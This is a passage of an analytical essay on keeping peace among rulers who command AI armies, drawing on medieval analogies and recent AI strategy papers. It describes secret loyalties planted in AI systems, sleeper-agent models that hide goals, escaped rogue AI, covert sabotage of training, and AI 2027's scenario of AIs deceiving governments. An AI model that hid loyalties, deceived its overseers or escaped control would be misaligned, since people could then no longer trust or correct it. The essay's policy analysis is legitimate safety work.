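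Other readers questioned Herd's premises. One pointed out that if the first attack wins so easily, the first owner of AGI could also stop everyone else from building it, so there would never be many owners. The two premises do conflict, but an owner might hold back from an attack he would win because of the deaths it would cause, and so let rivals appear. Another reader doubted that attack beats defence so clearly outside biology. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, see a strong advantage for attackers in bioterrorism and in hacking infrastructure such as power grids. Those are only part of what an army does, and nobody knows how decisive fighting between AI forces would be.

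Hendrycks and his co-authors also recall two first strikes that never happened. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear attacks on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme. So a power with a temporary lead may let it lapse. But a ruler commanding AI would not need the cooperation of generals, bomber crews, allies and voters, as an American president did.

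However, obedient machines could make retaliation more reliable. Unlike the Tajik commanders' men, robots could go on fighting after their owner's death if he had ordered it, and an attacker could not frighten or bribe them into going home. An owner could announce such an order in advance to deter his rivals. The danger is that a false alarm could trigger the retaliation, because no officer would be on duty to question it.

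Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked. German nobles were supposed to send a letter of defiance before attacking, so everyone knew who was responsible. A ruler who attacked by hacking, though, could cripple a rival anonymously, or leave traces that pointed to a third ruler and let the two destroy each other.

### Sabotage before anyone gets too strong

A ruler can also protect himself by keeping his rivals from becoming strong enough to attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the leading states already hold one another back in this way. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Each state would expect the others to sabotage any bid it made for dominance through AI, so none would try.

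The sabotage could escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on the project. Its hackers, or insiders it had bribed or blackmailed, could then secretly corrupt the training so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, the state could openly attack the data centre's cooling systems or power supply, then fire missiles at the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Defence would be difficult, because a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

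In the pillage game with production, lords had good reason to stop one another from improving their land. Sabotaging rival AI projects keeps the peace in the same way, by preventing improvements. Hendrycks and his co-authors count some of the resulting delay as a benefit, since it might postpone superintelligence until people can control it better.

They also require the parties to be rational, to understand which acts will provoke which responses, and to remain open to attack. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences to preserve a similar vulnerability. A breakthrough could remove this vulnerability, for example by revealing the position of every nuclear submarine or by shooting down all incoming missiles.

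*Against racing to AGI* (2025) takes deterrence seriously but doubts that it could permanently halt AI progress rather than slow it. If projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only remaining deterrent would be the threat of missiles, which the paper considers dangerously unstable.

All of this concerns states, which would still have their territory, army and perhaps nuclear weapons after losing a data centre. For a ruler whose army runs in that data centre, losing it would be like losing a war, so he might respond to even minor sabotage as he would to an attempt on his life. The early steps, which give states room to warn one another, would then be much less useful. Heads of companies have no missiles and could go to prison for hacking a competitor. The theory fits best if the rulers are heads of state whose AI obeys them personally, because they could use both missiles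 and cyberattacks.

AI training sometimes fails for ordinary reasons, so sabotage can look like an accident. Hendrycks and his co-authors see covert sabotage as a way to disrupt a project with little diplomatic fallout. But a suspicious ruler could also blame a real accident on a rival and retaliate.

### Common enemies

Greek oligarchs stayed united partly because quarrels among them gave the poor a chance to overthrow them. Rulers with automated police and workers would have much less to fear from the poor. Forethought expects that strikes and civil disobedience might achieve nothing if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

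If rulers no longer feared a popular revolt, they would have one less reason to cooperate, but they would also lose a way of hurting one another. Siena's excluded nobles had needed the poorer artisans to overthrow the government. If crowds can't beat machines, a ruler gains little by stirring up his rival's subjects. We can't tell whether weaker popular resistance would make war among the rulers more likely.

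An AI that escaped human control would threaten all the rulers at once. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) similarly argues that rogue AI, terrorists using AI and mass unemployment would hurt both the United States and China, whichever had built the systems.

Greif's study of Genoa suggests that a common enemy brings lasting peace only if nobody can make a separate deal with it and the danger leaves the rivals weaker. Neither condition is safe to assume if the enemy is a rogue AI. In the scenario *AI 2027*, American intelligence agencies worry most that such an AI might escape and ally with a foreign adversary for protection. Icelandic chieftains had made that sort of deal with the king of Norway. One obvious defence against a dangerous AI is a stronger AI, which a ruler could later use against his rivals.

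Fear of falling behind may also outweigh the shared danger. Before the first atomic test, some scientists worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton thought a risk above three in a million would be unacceptable. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that governments racing one another could accept a 10 per cent or higher risk of losing control of AI.

### An AI in place of the podestà

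Genoa hired its podestà from another city, and he had his own soldiers. Rulers who together controlled all the strongest AI would have no such outsider to hire. They could try to build a neutral judge, or build their agreement into the weapons.

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article for the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building treaty compliance into AI agents. Each state's agents would follow its orders unless an order would breach a particular treaty, which might forbid them to attack another country's critical infrastructure, help with a coup or carry out uncontrollably fast AI research. A state could then commit itself to a treaty without relying on the good faith of its future leaders.

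The article leaves out agents that private people deploy, but a few rulers could sign the same kind of agreement. An otherwise obedient army would then refuse its owner's order to start a war with another signatory, so he would no longer be fully armed. His rivals would still need to know that he had installed the treaty-following version of the agents, had not retrained them, and had no second army without them. Agents might also exploit loopholes in the treaty's wording.

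The rulers could set up one arbiter above them all instead of changing every army. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution run by AGI could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The goals of human institutions drift as new people take over, but computers can preserve a detailed record of an institution's goals without error, and AI systems can check each new version against that record. They think such an institution could last that long if most of the world's economic and military powers created it and gave it the means to defend itself.

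*AI 2027* describes an arbiter of this kind. In the darker ending, the leading American and Chinese AIs design an AI called Consensus-1 to enforce a treaty between the two countries, even against later orders or retraining. Both countries gradually replace their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. But the AIs designing it have been deceiving their governments, and they build it to serve themselves.

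An AI arbiter with all the weapons could defeat an attacker alone, whereas Genoa's podestà needed the victim's help. The rulers would have accepted a strongman, and their safety from one another would depend entirely on its design. They could instead give it only enough force to tip a fight, as Genoa did, but a weak arbiter can keep the peace only while the rivals stay roughly equal, and their forces might grow or shrink within months.

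An AI judge would be easier to keep neutral in some ways. It has no family and no use for property, so it would not need the rules that barred the podestà from local marriages and business. But Genoa could hire men who had grown up under other governments, while everyone capable of building an AI judge would be one of the rulers or work for one. The most advanced ruler could build the best judge, but that judge would also be the hardest for his rivals to check.

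The podestà normally served for a year and then faced auditors who could fine him. If the rulers replaced an AI arbiter every year, they would have to agree each time on who would design the next one, and a ruler who corrupted a single replacement could win everything. If they never replaced it, any design mistake could be permanent.

### Secret loyalties

Forethought warns that someone could build AI that appears to serve the law but secretly serves him. A company head who had replaced his engineers with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually to military systems, without any other human knowing. Forethought cites experiments with "sleeper agents", models that hid their true goals until they could act on them. Tests might miss a secret loyalty, especially if the company's technology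 was far ahead of the testers'.

Secret loyalty to one ruler would compromise an AI arbiter more easily than bribery could compromise the podestà, because the AI would need no payment. It could settle every small dispute fairly for years and side with that ruler only when he was ready to attack. A record of fair judgements would therefore be weak evidence of neutrality.

Suspicion alone could prevent rulers from agreeing to disarm. Suppose a ruler values life under an honest arbiter at 100, life with his own army at 70, and life under an arbiter that secretly serves a rival at zero. He will give up his army only if he thinks the chance that the arbiter serves a rival is below 30 per cent.

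In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's model Agent-4 plans to make its successor secretly loyal to Agent-4 rather than to any person, while appearing to follow the company's rules. Safety researchers find fairly clear evidence that their methods could not reliably detect this kind of deception. This does not prove that Agent-4 is deceiving them, and the project's defenders blame the warning signs on unreliable tests.

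Forethought recommends that militaries buy AI from several independent suppliers. Rulers could similarly settle disputes by majority vote among AI judges, with each ruler supplying one. If there are three judges and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, a majority will be corrupt less than 3 per cent of the time. Even if every judge favoured its maker, the third ruler's judge would settle any dispute between the other two. But if all three judges descended from one model with a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the risk would still be 10 per cent. The method also needs at least three rulers.

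### Checking what a rival is building

Before trusting any such agreement, rulers would want to see what the others were doing. Several proposals from 2026 address this, mostly for the United States and China. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a plan for a "verified slowdown" that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. This is the *AI 2040* scenario that Rodriguez and Cox present.

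Under the plan, the two countries move nearly all their AI chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors install monitoring equipment and check it for tampering. Other auditors watch the chip factories. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the technology would take one to two years to prepare. Its writer is an interested supporter who has recommended grants to groups building the technology.

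The plan aims to account for at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips. The remaining chips could not match the others in an open race. But if the agreement held back research on the monitored chips, a hidden project running the rest without limits would gain ground every month. Better software would also reduce the number of chips it needed.

Choussat and Khoja, of the Center for AI Safety, think the United States and China could start monitoring each other's AI companies without new technology. They point out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. They concede that monitoring tools that also protect trade secrets are not yet robust against a state determined to fool them, so inspectors from each country would instead work inside the other's AI companies. They would read messages, code and records of chip use, question employees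 and visit data centres. The companies already record much of this information. The inspectors would learn trade secrets, but Choussat and Khoja think states can already steal most of them. If either country refused, the other could still slow it down through export controls or sabotage.

This proposal relies on companies having human employees. An inspector can ask an engineer why a large job ran overnight, and an unhappy employee can tell the inspector where to look. A ruler who had replaced his engineers with obedient AI would have no such employees, and his machines could fabricate convincing records for the inspectors.

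AI could help the inspectors too, since it could read every message and line of code, which no human team could do. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that an AI inspector could examine a secret project and tell rivals only whether it complied with the agreement. Genoa's clans never had such close knowledge of each other's preparations. But the rulers would first have to agree on an inspector they all trusted, and secret loyalties make that hard.

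### Dividing command

Rome and Venice limited how long one man could command, partly so that soldiers would not become attached to him. Obedient machines don't grow loyal to a commander through years of campaigning with him, so long commands might be less dangerous than they were in Rome. But whoever controls their training can change whom the machines obey, perhaps within days. Rotating the commander every month would achieve little if one person always controlled the training, just as rotating offices did little in Florence once the Medici controlled who was eligible.

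The rulers could make their weapons depend on one another's permission instead. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a coded authorisation. They propose these chips to prevent smuggling, but they also suggest joint off-switches for dangerous AI projects. If each ruler held part of the code, none could keep his machines running without the others' consent.

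Much would depend on how many rulers must agree to use the off switch. If any two of three rulers could switch off the third's machines, they could disarm him and divide his property, just as two of three equal owners could rob the third in Jordan's game. If each ruler alone could switch off everyone's machines, including his own, no majority could exploit him. But an angry or frightened ruler could then disarm the whole group, which would be dangerous if anyone outside it had an army. The scheme also wouldn't protect anyone from a ruler with hidden chips.

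### Trade and marriage

Farmers and carriers tend to stop work when they expect soldiers, so war reduced lords' income. Robots would keep working as long as somebody protected and powered them. Their owner could therefore keep collecting income during a war, much as armed groups in Sierra Leone kept collecting diamonds throughout the war there. If a war would destroy so little, a small change in strength may be enough to start one.

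For now, AI owners share a chip supply chain that war could destroy. Choussat and Khoja call it the most fragile and specialised industry in the world. Rulers who all bought from the same few factories would lose their supply of new chips if they fought over those factories. This restraint would weaken if each ruler used robots to build his own factories.

A leading ruler could create another shared income by promising his rivals part of the wealth from AI. *Treaty-Following AI* considers such promises between states and notes that they are hard to enforce later. The leader has most reason to keep paying while his rivals can still hurt him, and could stop once they can't. AI agents that refused to breach the treaty might help enforce it, provided nobody could retrain them.

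Great wealth might also make conquest less attractive, since a ruler who can already have almost anything he wants may gain little from owning twice as much. In the example of the armed owners, if sole control were worth 110 instead of 200, attacking would be worth less than waiting in every case except the one with twenty owners and shared software. But this restraint only works on rulers who want comfort. One who wants to dominate, or who believes he will never be safe while a rival lives, could still attack.

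AI does little to change marriage between ruling families. The children of company heads or presidents could marry one another as princes and princesses did, and their relatives could carry messages between the two sides. But European dynasties took generations to build their networks of marriages, while a rival's new weapons might appear in months. Inspectors living at a rival's data centre could serve some of the same purposes sooner, by reporting what they saw, giving the two rulers a way to talk, and serving as hostages.

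Forethought thinks coup leaders might use AI to stay in power indefinitely. That would reduce wars over inheritance, like those that followed Louis XIV's marriage, but it would also remove the chance of a more peaceful heir.

The entries below assume that the rulers are roughly equally strong and that their machines obey them. A ruler much stronger than the others would have little to fear from any of these restraints except an arbiter or an off-switch that he could not disable.

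| Restraint | What it depended on | How AI could weaken it | How AI could strengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to retaliate | A loser who could still fight | Surprise attacks on a few data centres, by attackers nobody can identify | Machines that retaliate even after their owner's death |
| Common enemy | A danger that no rival could ally with | Rulers have less to fear from revolt | An escaped AI would threaten all of them |
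| Outside judge | A neutral outsider who could tip a fight but not win one | No outsider to hire, and secret loyalties in an AI judge | A judge with no family and no use for money |
| Partial disarmament with rotation | Shared control of force and short commands | Whoever controls training can change whom the machines obey | Weapons that need other rulers' permission to work |
| Shared income | Workers and trade that war would scatter | Robots keep working during a war | Dependence on the same chip factories, while it lasts |
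| Marriage ties | Living relatives in rival families | Weapons change faster than families can intermarry | Little direct effect |
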